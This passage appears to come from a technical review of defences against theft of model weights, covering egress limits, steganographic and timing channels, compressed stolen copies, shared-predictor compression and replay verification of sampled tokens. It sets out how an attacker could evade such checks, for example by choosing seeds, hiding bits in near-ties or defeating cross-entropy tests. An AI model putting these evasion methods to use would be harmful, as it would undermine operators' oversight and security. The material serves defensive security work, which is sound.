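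Tool calls can leave the cluster through a different connection from the one customers use. When a model searches the web or opens a page, a meter on the customers' connection then under-counts, because it records the final answer but not the tool requests. A web address is short, but a compromised server can put any data in it, and the website's owner can read it. The choice of page also carries information, about 20 bits if it is one of a million. The machines that run the tools therefore need their own meter, and their traffic has to count towards the same limit.

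Images and audio can hide far more data than text. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has three colour values per pixel, each normally stored in 8 bits. Changing only the last bit of each value makes no visible difference, but can hide 3.1 million bits, as many as about 4,500 text answers could. A byte meter also over-counts here, by a factor of eight for an uncompressed picture, but the hidden capacity is still large. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022) demonstrates a more sophisticated method, which can also evade statistical tests, on a language model, an audio model and an image model. Karvonen expected images and audio to be harder to filter than text, and suggested passing them through weak models that compress and rebuild them. An operator should probably give media a separate, stricter limit, since they could leak the weights much sooner than text.

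Chat services usually stream their answers, sending tokens as the model produces them. If each four-byte token travels in its own packet with at least 40 bytes of headers, the 2,000-byte answer becomes at least 22,000 bytes. The headers are mostly predictable, so the meter over-counts by a factor of at least eleven compared with the plain text.

A byte count also misses the timing of packets. Hopper and colleagues count pauses as part of a message, and give the example of a speaker who waits an extra half second between words. If an accomplice can reliably tell whether each token arrived promptly or slightly late, the delays carry 1 bit per token, or 500 bits for the example answer, which is nearly as much as the text can hide. Internet delays would obscure some of this signal, but a thief with enough time could repeat it. Rinberg and colleagues exclude timing from their analysis, so their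 limits on hidden text don't cover it.

Other details of the traffic, such as which requests fail or which of two accounts gets its answer first, can carry smaller amounts of information. Finding every such channel is impossible in general, and closing all the known ones is often too expensive. Hopper and colleagues cite a US Department of Defense guide that recommends limiting the capacity of these channels and auditing their use. Their theorem suggests that an audit can fail against a skilled sender, so the limit matters more. The fixed release intervals described earlier would also work for streamed answers, with the gateway sending, say, 20 tokens every half second. The inference server could then signal only by falling so far behind that the gateway had nothing to send, and the gateway can count how often that happens.

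## Compressing stolen weights and compressing honest answers

The minimum time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave the cluster. Compressing the weights before sending them reduces the number of days a thief needs, but if the operator compresses the answers sent to customers, it can set a lower limit on that rate without turning customers away.

### How small a stolen copy can get

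Developers already compress weights to make models cheaper to run. They round each weight to one of a few permitted values, so that it takes, for example, 4 bits instead of 16. *ShamAN-Q* (2026) describes 4 bits per weight as well established and 2 bits as maturing. A program can get below 1 bit per weight only by storing weights in groups, because a weight stored separately takes at least one bit.

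An operator's compressed model has to answer customers quickly and well, but a stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has received it and repaired it with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Davis Brown and three colleagues, measures how much smaller a copy can get under these looser conditions. They compressed two open models, repaired them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

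| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU at 1.15 bits per weight. A leading conventional method scored 23.5 at the same size, no better than guessing. The repair used 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the 7 trillion used in the original training. Random weights given the same repair scored 25.6, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy. But MMLU probably understates the damage, because the repaired model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from about 27 to 40.

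Brown and colleagues call the 1.15-bit result 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. An earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed up to 16-fold compression, and the later paper extends the range to 100-fold.

The evidence for the larger figures is much weaker. Qwen2-7B lost 22 points at about 1.5 bits per weight, and at 3 bits the conventional method did just as well. Qwen2-7B got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so it isn't clear whether it is harder to compress or just needed more training. The most alarming figure, a 160-fold reduction of Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, is based only on the average error in the weights. A small average error can still ruin a model if it falls on weights that matter, and the team didn't run full evaluations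 of the Llama models.

Other researchers disagree about the limit too. According to *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), some studies find little or no loss at very low precision if the model is trained for it, while others find substantial loss below 6 bits, largely because they evaluate models differently. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from theory that 1.58 bits is the lowest workable precision, yet *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports about the same performance at 0.8 to 0.9 bits as at 1.11 bits. The theoretical limit applies to models that run on low-precision weights, but a thief can convert the copy back to 16-bit weights before repairing it, so the limit probably offers an operator little protection.

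The stolen weights may also start at fewer than 16 bits each. *1-Bit Wonder* mentions that frontier models such as Kimi-K2 already use compressed weights. If the server holds 4-bit weights, compressing them to 1.15 bits each shrinks the file only 3.5-fold.

The compressed size matters more than the compression ratio. At 1.15 bits per weight, the 3.6-terabyte example model takes up 259 gigabytes, less than the 300 gigabytes its service sends out on an ordinary day. Nobody knows whether this much compression would damage a model with 1.8 trillion weights more than one with 1.5 billion, but an operator shouldn't count on that.

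A thief might instead use the cluster to train a smaller imitation of the model and steal that. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that this would be hard to hide because the training would occupy many GPUs for a while.

### How long a leak would take

Brown and colleagues also estimate how many days a theft would take if the thief controls a server and collects hidden data through fake customer accounts:

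$$T = \frac{M \cdot c}{E \cdot N \cdot s}$$

- *T* is the time in days.
- *M* is the size of the weights, 2.88 × 10¹³ bits for the example model.
- *c* is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, which they set at 1/32.
- *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day. Ten pages of text come to 240,000.
- *N* is the number of accounts the thief uses each day. They assume 200,000, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users.
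- *s* is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data, which they set at 0.1.

With text alone, the accounts collect 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day, or 600 megabytes. At that rate, collecting the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, and the compressed copy 188 days.

The chance of success depends on *p*, the probability that the operator detects the theft on any given day. The thief gets through one day with probability 1 − *p*, and through all *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At the paper's value of 0.1 percent a day, the results are as follows:

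| Daily output to each account | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time, 32-fold compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

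One image a day shortens the theft by a factor of 51, more than the assumed compression does.

Several of the assumptions favour the thief. Compression by a factor of 32 leaves half a bit per weight, which is lower than any level tested on MMLU. With the 14-fold reduction at which the small model still worked, the text-only theft takes 431 days and succeeds 65 percent of the time. The value of *s* comes from a method that hides up to 5 bits per word, but typical chatbot answers have an entropy of only about 1.9 bits per word. A thief who wants the answers to look normal would therefore need about two and a half times as long, unless the accounts are used to request unusually unpredictable text.

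The detection rate is the weakest assumption. A rate of 0.1 percent a day means an operator would typically need years to notice 200,000 fake accounts receiving altered answers. At 1 percent a day, the 188-day theft's chance of success falls from 83 to 15 percent. But the 3.7-day theft still succeeds 96 percent of the time, so better detection helps much less if the operator hasn't first slowed the leak.

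The formula also treats *p* as constant, however much the thief does. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge leaving out the computation needed to compress the weights on the server, which an operator might notice.

Other assumptions may favour the defender. Ten pages a day is light use for an account that runs AI agents, so a thief could use far fewer accounts with heavier traffic. Together, all 200,000 accounts receive only 6 gigabytes of text a day, or 2 percent of the example service's output.

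One remedy for the problem with images is to generate media on separate machines. The language model's server sends a short text description to an image generator, so the link between them only needs enough capacity for text. A thief on the language model's server then can't use the image data. This remedy doesn't work for a model that produces images itself.

### Defences in the weights themselves

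An operator can try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small model on 100 million tokens with a penalty for similar patterns in different rows of a weight matrix, because compression exploits such patterns. The compressed copy needed 3 to 10 percent more bits for the same accuracy. At best, this lengthens the 188-day theft to 206 days, which hardly seems worth changing a production model for.

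Brown and colleagues also tested a variant of Greenblatt's defence of regularly shuffling the weights so that stolen pieces don't fit together. Their version, an idea from his colleague Buck Shlegeris, rotates parts of the model instead of reordering them. It works because a language model compares tokens using two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and only their product affects the comparison. The operator can pick any invertible matrix *O* and replace the pair with

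$$W_Q' = O^{-\top} W_Q, \qquad W_K' = O W_K$$

The product stays the same, because *O* cancels out:

$$W_Q'^{\top} W_K' = W_Q^{\top} O^{-1} O W_K = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

The unchanging product also gives the thief a fixed reference for lining up the stolen pieces. Brown and colleagues used it to undo the rotation for one layer, then restored the layer's performance with a few dozen training steps. Relearning all the layers at once was much harder. They conclude that the rotation isn't enough by itself, but it may still slow the thief down and increase the computing power needed. Adding noise to the weights made the pieces harder to align but reduced MMLU performance by 6 percent. The researchers expect a skilled attacker to filter the noise out.

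Their preferred defence is a forensic watermark, which can help trace a theft but doesn't slow it. The operator makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in each copy of the model. Together, these changes encode 128 bits that record when and where the copy was in use. If a stolen model turns up, the owner can read the mark and learn which server leaked it. Computing the mark for one layer takes a tenth of a second. The owner could still read all 128 bits after the model was trained on a further 1.2 million tokens.

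That test is easy compared with the attack the same paper expects, in which a thief squeezes the weights to about one bit each and retrains on a billion tokens. Such an attack would probably damage the mark far more. The team also didn't test the mark against deliberate removal. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists removal among the main attacks on watermarks, along with collusion, in which attackers combine differently marked copies. Collusion is a particular concern if every server has its own mark, because a thief who has broken into two servers can compare their weights.

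Newer schemes are designed to withstand such attackers. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) assumes that an adversary may change the weights at will and try to remove or forge marks. Its scheme is meant for companies that license their weights to several customers, and relies mainly on inspecting the weights, which is common in commercial copyright disputes. A state that runs a stolen model in secret won't submit it for inspection. The owner could look for a mark in the model's answers instead, but *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) explains how someone who hosts a stolen model can learn such a mark and suppress it.

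### A small model at both ends of the cable

The operator can compress answers much further than ordinary file compression does, by using a language model to predict them. Greenblatt proposed putting the same weak model inside and outside the protected data centre. It can be an open model or an old one that the company can afford to lose. An answer then travels as follows:

1. The outer data centre sends the customer's prompt in and keeps a copy.
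2. The strong model writes the answer in the inner data centre.
3. The weak model in the inner data centre computes how likely each token was, and a program uses these probabilities to encode the answer.
4. Only the code leaves the inner data centre.
5. The weak model in the outer data centre computes the same probabilities, and a program uses them to recover the exact answer.

The encoding method is called arithmetic coding. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) explains that it represents a whole message as a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 that narrows with each token. Suppose the three tokens in the earlier vocabulary keep their probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 throughout. If the answer starts with the first token, the stretch runs from 0 to 0.665. If the second token comes next, the program divides that stretch in the same proportions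 and keeps the middle part, from 0.442 to 0.605. Any number in that part, such as 0.5, identifies both tokens.

A narrower stretch takes more binary digits to specify. This one is 0.163 wide, so it takes about log₂(1/0.163) = 2.6 bits. Numbering the tokens without regard to their probabilities would take 3.2 bits. Tokens to which the weak model gives a very high probability barely narrow the stretch, so sending them takes almost no extra bits. Greenblatt would therefore train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and train the strong model to write short answers that the weak one can predict.

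The earlier figure of about 1.4 bits per token for chatbot conversations comes from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, which tested this kind of compression with an open model of 7 billion weights as the predictor. By itself, the model produced codes that averaged 18 percent of the size of plain token numbers, or 2.7 bits per token. Adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, each trained for one topic, cut this to 9 percent. Both data centres need the same adapters and a way to choose between them. A program that chose from the prompt alone found the right topic only 55 percent of the time, but the codes still averaged 10 percent of the original size because adapters for related topics also helped.

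The gain depends on the text. Adapters for computer code cut the ratio from 0.28 to 0.10, while the average improvement on Wikipedia articles was only from 0.176 to 0.148. The conversations came from collections published in 2023 and 2024, so an operator would need to measure how well its current models' answers compress.

Compression also takes computing power. The inner weak model can score a finished answer in one pass, but the outer one has to decode the answer one token at a time, because each prediction depends on the tokens already recovered. Customers would wait longer unless the operator sent the code in small batches while the strong model was still writing.

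For the service that sends 300 gigabytes of plain text a day, the two kinds of compression combine as follows, if the limit exactly matches the traffic and the thief uses all of it:

| Size of the stolen copy | Plain text, 300 GB a day | Shared weak model, 25 GB a day | With adapters, 13 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight, 3.6 TB | 12 days | 142 days | 274 days |
| 4 bits per weight, 900 GB | 3 days | 36 days | 69 days |
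| 1.15 bits per weight, 259 GB | 21 hours | 10 days | 20 days |

If the thief compresses the weights and the operator compresses honest answers as well as these experiments suggest, the minimum time to steal the weights rises from 12 days to 20, but if only the thief uses compression, it falls to less than a day.

These times apply to a thief who replaces every answer with stolen data. Arithmetic coding does much less against a thief who hides data in plausible answers, because the entropy of those answers already limits how much the thief can hide. The operator can lower that limit only by sending out less information.

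### Shorter answers and ten-bit answers

The simplest way to send less is to ask the strong model for a shorter answer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* had Anthropic's Opus model solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite each solution as succinctly as possible, keeping enough to infer the result. Arithmetic coding reduced a full solution to 0.073 of its uncompressed size. A rewrite took up 0.039 of that same uncompressed size, or 0.034 if the program picked the most compressible of ten rewrites. With a smaller model, a typical rewrite was 3.6 times shorter but needed nearly twice as many bits per character, so it saved about half the bits.

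Choosing the most compressible version of an answer made little difference to accuracy. But the tests measured only whether the result was right, and a student who wants an explanation may find the short version much less useful.

The paper's most extreme method resembles the game of twenty questions. A weak model, here Anthropic's Haiku, tries the problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave the inner data centre, whereas an average Opus solution to one of the competition problems would take about 18,000 bits as plain token numbers. The questions don't have to be sent in if an identical copy of Haiku inside can generate them from the same prompt.

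On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially couldn't, this recovered 23 to 72 percent of the gap on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. The team also had Haiku answer its own questions, which shows how much of the improvement came from simply thinking again:

| Test | Problems | Recovered when Haiku answers | Recovered when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
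| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Haiku did nearly as well without Opus on most of the tests, and better on two. The 72 percent figure is based on only 12 problems. In nearly a third of the successful cases, Opus had answered yes to every question, and Haiku corrected its own mistake anyway.

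Opus may also have had help that it wouldn't have in real use. The main text says Opus saw the correct answer while responding to Haiku's questions, although an appendix says the main results used Opus's own solution. In a variant where Opus definitely worked from its own solution, average recovery over all the problems that weren't easy was 22.0 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for Haiku alone. That variant also added a judge that could stop the questioning early, so the poor result may not be due only to Opus lacking the correct answer.

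The transcripts suggest that the questions are the main obstacle. When Haiku had set up a problem wrongly, it often asked about the individual steps, which were fine, and never about the setup. With programs, it asked about optional features and missed the bug. Going from 10 to 100 questions brought small and inconsistent gains. Having Opus write the questions helped more on the Python and expert tests, raising recovery to 51.5 and 13.1 percent respectively, but this is unrealistic because those questions would also have to leave the inner data centre.

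Some requests don't suit the method. If a customer wants the square root of 17 to five decimal places and the weak model can't calculate it, ten yes/no answers to its questions are unlikely to help. The experiments covered only problems with checkable answers, so they show little about how well the method works for advice or fiction.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about the paper by its first author, Roy Rinberg, converts the ratios into the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day. The theft would take at least one day without compression, 5 days with a shared model, 10 with adapters and 20 with rewrites. Ten-bit answers would raise the minimum to 250 days if they worked every time, but Rinberg says they don't.

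If a method compresses half of all answers from 700 bits to ten and the rest still need 700, the average is 355 bits. Total traffic therefore falls by only about half, even though the compressed answers shrink seventyfold. For this reason, Rinberg thinks a reliable method with a modest ratio would be more valuable than one that sometimes achieves an extreme ratio.

He also gives a case in which even good compression would delay a thief only briefly. A company may run a public model with a private adapter, which is typically only 10 to 200 megabytes. If its staff generate 0.7 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, a thief sending data at that rate could steal the adapter in 20 minutes to 7 hours.

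### When the two copies disagree

Arithmetic coding can fail if the two weak models compute even slightly different probabilities. The rounding differences that occasionally change a sampled token can also make the outer data centre decode a token incorrectly. Its weak model then predicts from the wrong text, and the rest of the answer usually becomes nonsense. Experiments that encode and decode on one machine seldom have this problem, but this scheme requires two machines in different places.

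The operator can avoid most disagreements by using the same chips, software, number format and batch sizes at both ends, though this reduces speed somewhat. It could also use a code that tolerates small differences. In Adler and Tang's method, both sides convert their probabilities to a shared set of coarser values, and the sender adds "helper bits" so that both choose the same ones. They prove that decoding always works if the differences stay below a set bound. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) addresses the same problem.

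This protection makes the codes longer. When *Haiku to Opus* tested Adler and Tang's method on 90 question-and-answer transcripts, the code took 0.75 bits per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.45 for the same model. Part of the difference came from checksums, which reveal when decoding has failed. The inner data centre could then resend the answer in plain form, but the operator would have to leave room for this in the egress limit, and a thief could use that room by deliberately causing failures.

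The yes/no method has a simpler remedy. If the inner copy of Haiku might produce different questions from the outer one, the operator can send the questions in over a one-way link. Incoming data doesn't count against the egress limit, so the method still uses ten bits of egress.

### Layered serving

The layered service mentioned earlier, in which a weaker gateway model writes the text that customers read, could combine these methods. If ten yes/no answers don't produce a good enough text, the strong model sends a short rewrite. If that isn't suitable either, it sends the full answer in compressed form. The inner data centre can often determine in advance which method is needed by running the weak model itself and checking the result.

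Rinberg also imagines more than two layers, with the best model at the centre and a tighter limit at each step inwards. He thinks an operator could build this today with exact compression, but not with methods that change the answer, since those can fail without anyone noticing. Customers might not realise that a weaker model had answered their medical or legal question.

Layering also depends on less capable models being less dangerous to lose. The gateway model sits outside the strictest limit, so its weights are easier to steal. A weaker gateway model is safer to lose, but it predicts the strong model's answers less accurately and needs more bits to reproduce them. If the company would consider it a disaster to lose any model good enough for this job, the outer layer needs a strict limit too, and layering helps very little.

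## Checking answers by replaying them on a trusted server

An answer of 500 tokens can hide about 700 bits because the model could plausibly have written many other answers. But once the operator fixes the sampling seed, almost every token has only one correct value. A second server that the operator trusts can therefore recompute a logged answer and find tokens that the model shouldn't have produced, a check called replay verification.

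When a sentence could continue equally well with "large" or "big", a thief can hide one bit in the choice without readers being able to tell. A trusted server can replay the generation with the same random seed to find which word should have come next. If it should have been "big", then "large" is evidence of tampering.

### The steps of a replay

The system that Rinberg and colleagues propose works roughly like this:

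1. The gateway logs each prompt and answer, together with the seed, the settings and the exact versions of the model and serving software.
2. A random process selects some of the logged answers.
3. A trusted server with its own copy of the weights reads the prompt and answer in one prefill pass, which gives the model's scores for the next token at every position.
4. The trusted server uses the seed to work out which token the sampler should have picked at each position, and scores the token that the customer received.
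5. Software combines the scores over many tokens, and security staff investigate if the result passes a threshold.

The gateway has to keep the log, because a compromised inference server could record the correct answer and send a different one. An attacker who reached the log later could still rewrite it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps that compute a short fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor can later ask for the original data, and altered data won't match the recorded fingerprint. The taps are designed for checking compliance with international agreements on AI, but an operator could use the same idea to protect its logs.

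The random selection must be secret. If a thief could predict which answers the trusted server would check, the thief would hide data only in the others.

In the third step, the trusted server takes the text that the customer received and computes, at each position, what should have come next. If the server wrote its own answer instead, one harmless difference, such as "the cat sat beside" in place of "the cat sat on", would make the two texts diverge, and every later token would look wrong. Checking the received text also takes little compute, since it needs only prefill.

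An alarm doesn't prove theft, because a software bug or a wrong setting can also produce the wrong tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest starting with a lower output limit for the account or machine involved. Staff can then isolate the machine, examine its code and access logs, and ask the customer what they were doing. If several machines raise related alarms, the company should treat them as one incident.

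### Gumbel-Max sampling and benign mismatches

Two servers don't always compute exactly the same scores, which complicates replay. The sampling method determines when the difference affects the answer.

With the Gumbel-Max trick, the sampler uses the seed to draw a random number $g_i$ for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total

$$z_i + T g_i$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution.

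The earlier vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, at temperature 1. If the seed gives the random numbers 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4, the totals are 2.3, 2.5 and 0.4. The second token wins by 0.2, and a rounding error of a few thousandths can't change that. But if the second random number is 1.301, the margin is only 0.001. A tiny difference between the two servers' scores can then put the first token ahead on one of them. The result is a benign mismatch, a difference between served and replayed tokens caused by numerical noise.

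Most of the noise comes from the varying batch sizes described earlier, but different types of chip and software also contribute because they add numbers in different orders. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, a small numerical difference can change which parts handle a token and so change the scores much more.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that over 98 percent of tokens still matched exactly. Where they didn't, typically only two or three tokens were possible. Rinberg and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answer one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the points they compared, all the answers that had agreed so far continued with the same token. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8 percent, so serving conditions probably caused most of the noise in OpenAI's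 answers.

An operator could try to remove the noise by turning off variable batches, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that this severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle. Engineers can also rewrite the GPU routines so that batch size doesn't affect the result, but this slows down every request. Without noise, a single wrong token would show that something had gone wrong. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary anyway, because companies use several kinds of GPU and software.

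### The exfiltration game

To prove limits on what a thief can send, Rinberg and colleagues describe theft as a game:

1. The game draws a random string of bits, which stands for a piece of the weights, and a random seed.
2. An attacker in control of the inference server sees both and writes an answer.
3. A warden who also has the seed inspects the answer. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses.
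4. Otherwise, an accomplice outside reads the answer and tries to recover the string. The attackers win if every bit is right.

The attackers can agree on any code beforehand and may have the model's exact probabilities outside the cluster. The accomplice also knows the seed in one version of the game, but not in a harder version. Random bits are a reasonable substitute for weights, because a thief would compress the weights first and well-compressed data looks random.

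The results depend on nobody having tampered with the logs, the random selection or the trusted server's code. They also depend on every outgoing answer belonging to a logged prompt, and on attackers being unable to use timing or other side channels.

The assumptions about the seed are less consistent. The main text lets the outside accomplice choose seeds, while an appendix says attackers must not be able to choose or influence them. The appendix's rule is safer. A compromised server that could choose its own seed might try about 1,000, keep the one whose answer happened to encode the next 10 bits, and pass every check, because each token would be correct for the logged seed. That is a lot of computation for 10 bits, but a server that could choose fresh random numbers for every token could hide a bit wherever the model had two good options, with only a few tries each time. The gateway should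 therefore generate the seed, and customers shouldn't be able to set it.

### Counting the tokens that would pass

Rinberg and colleagues don't try to guess which code a thief would use. They count how many different tokens would pass the check at each position. First they estimate each token's fixed-seed sampling likelihood, or FSSL, which is the probability that ordinary numerical noise would have led the sampler to pick that token with this seed. The admissible set at position *t* contains every token whose likelihood reaches a threshold τ:

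$$A_t(\tau) = \{\, i : \mathrm{FSSL}_t(i) \ge \tau \,\}$$

A thief who has to choose a token from the admissible set $A_t(\tau)$ can send at most $\log_2 |A_t(\tau)|$ bits at position $t$, which is zero if only one token is admissible.

The likelihood estimate has a flaw. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test, based on a token's rank by the model's score before the random numbers are added. With a rank cutoff of 8, the combined rule has three classes:

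- Safe tokens have a likelihood above the threshold. Each counts as $\log_2 |A_t(\tau)|$ bits of possible leakage.
- Suspicious tokens fall below the threshold but rank near the top. Each counts as $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.
- Dangerous tokens fail both tests. Each counts as the full size of the vocabulary, about 16 bits.

The rule was tested on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in up to 500 tokens at temperature 1. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the information that could leak fell below 0.5 percent of the maximum, which would make a theft more than 200 times slower.

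The maximum is 16 bits per token, and 0.5 percent of that is 0.08 bits. This maximum applies to a thief who can send any tokens, including gibberish that a simple perplexity filter would catch. A thief who already has to write plausible text is limited to about 1.4 bits per token, so the slowdown is about 17-fold, which is still a large improvement but much less than 200-fold.

The paper also gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract has 10⁻², or 1 percent, and the body has 10⁻² percent, or one token in 10,000. The graphs show the rate in percent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. Even at the lower rate, which is per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens would have about a 5 percent chance of containing a token that the rule classifies as dangerous, so an operator can't treat every such token as an emergency.

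The 0.08 bits is an average over ordinary conversations, and a thief's accomplice could look for prompts with more near-ties. Longer prompts (4,000 to 12,000 tokens) weakened the results only slightly. The average also seems to depend on suspicious tokens staying as rare as in honest answers, where they made up less than 0.5 percent of tokens. If the operator ignored suspicious tokens, a thief could send one at every position and leak up to 3 bits per token.

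### Bounds from theory

A simpler calculation gives an even smaller leak. Suppose that 2 percent of positions are branching points, where noise leaves two admissible tokens, and that every other position has only one. The thief can then send one bit at 2 percent of positions and nothing elsewhere:

$$0.02 \times \log_2 2 = 0.02 \text{ bits per token}$$

Rinberg and colleagues prove a bound of this form, plus a small margin, for an accomplice who doesn't know the seed. The proof assumes that the random numbers depend on the tokens already chosen, and that the server lacks the time to search many possible answers for one with unusually many branching points. They say it is unclear how closely real traffic matches these assumptions.

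Another theorem is supposed to be tighter, in exchange for a stricter system in which the server has to commit to each token before it gets the random numbers for the next. As printed, it isn't. For a share *p* of branching points with *q* options each, the formula is

$$\log_2 q - h(1-p) - (1-p)\log_2(q-1)$$

where *h* is the entropy of a yes/no event with the given probability. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, this comes to 1 − 0.14 − 0 = 0.86 bits per token, 43 times the simpler figure. With no branching points at all it gives one full bit per token, although the thief would have no choices left. The formula therefore seems to contain a mistake, and an operator shouldn't rely on it.

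The most general theorem limits the leak per token to the filter's threshold, even if the accomplice knows the seed. It also gives an upper limit on false alarms, but that limit is useless in practice. For a vocabulary of 2¹⁶ tokens and a threshold of 1 bit per token, the limit on the false-alarm probability for a 500-token answer is $2^{15 \times 500}$, far above 1. It only drops below 1 for thresholds above 16 bits per token, and a filter that loose would stop nothing. Operators have to measure false alarms on honest traffic instead.

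### Token-DiFR and honest mistakes

Karvonen and colleagues developed a closely related score, Token-DiFR, mainly to check whether companies that serve a model are running it correctly. The score is the amount by which the served token's total falls short of the winner's:

$$\delta = (z_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the token the trusted server would have picked and $t^*$ is the one the customer received. In the first example above, where the totals were 2.3, 2.5 and 0.4, serving the second token gives a score of 0, the first gives 0.2 and the third gives 2.1. The trusted server caps very large values and averages the scores over many tokens.

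The team tested this on three models with 2,000 prompts, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. Some configurations were honest but used different chips or software, and others contained deliberate faults. When a provider secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits, 300 tokens were enough to separate its answers from honest ones almost perfectly. Subtler faults took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

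One simulated bug, which resembles a slow theft, made the sampler ignore the model's scores 1 percent of the time and choose at random between the two most likely tokens. A thief who controlled those choices could send about 0.01 bits per token. When the honest answers came from several types of GPU, the average score couldn't distinguish this bug from ordinary noise on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the trusted server used the same hardware and software as the inference server, it found the bug within a few thousand tokens. Giving more weight to rare, large deviations also helped.

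A check that ignores the seed is much easier to fool. One such check is cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the text is under the model, on average. An attacker could adjust the temperature of a compressed model until this average matched the expected value. In tests, detection by cross-entropy then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

In tests, fingerprints of the model's internal calculations revealed 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But a fingerprint only shows that the calculations fit the text. A thief could write any text, run the model over it and produce a perfect fingerprint, so fingerprints alone don't protect against hidden messages.

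### Adding up evidence across answers

A patient thief can keep every token close to what noise could have produced, so each answer gives only weak evidence of theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines this evidence across many answers while limiting the risk of ever raising a false alarm.

A mismatch is more informative when the top token led by a wide margin, because numerical noise can easily change the result of a near-tie but rarely does so when the lead is clear. Honest tokens mismatched 10 to 40 percent of the time at the narrowest margins and less than 0.1 percent of the time at the widest. Checking only whether an answer contains a mismatch doesn't help, because 41 to 87 percent of honest answers did, depending on the model. The monitor therefore uses seven margin thresholds and records whether each answer contains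 a mismatch at or above each one.

The researchers first measured how often honest answers trigger each of these seven events, and set a cautious upper limit *q* on each rate. The monitor then works like a gambler who bets that the server is cheating. For each event it starts with a stake of 1, and after every answer it multiplies the stake by

$$1 + \lambda (A - q)$$

where *A* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets from earlier answers only.

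Suppose an event happens in at most 10 percent of honest answers and the bet is 5, the largest the method allows in that case. An answer with the event multiplies the stake by 5.5, and one without it halves the stake. If the server is honest and the event happens exactly 10 percent of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If a thief makes the event more common, the stake tends to grow.

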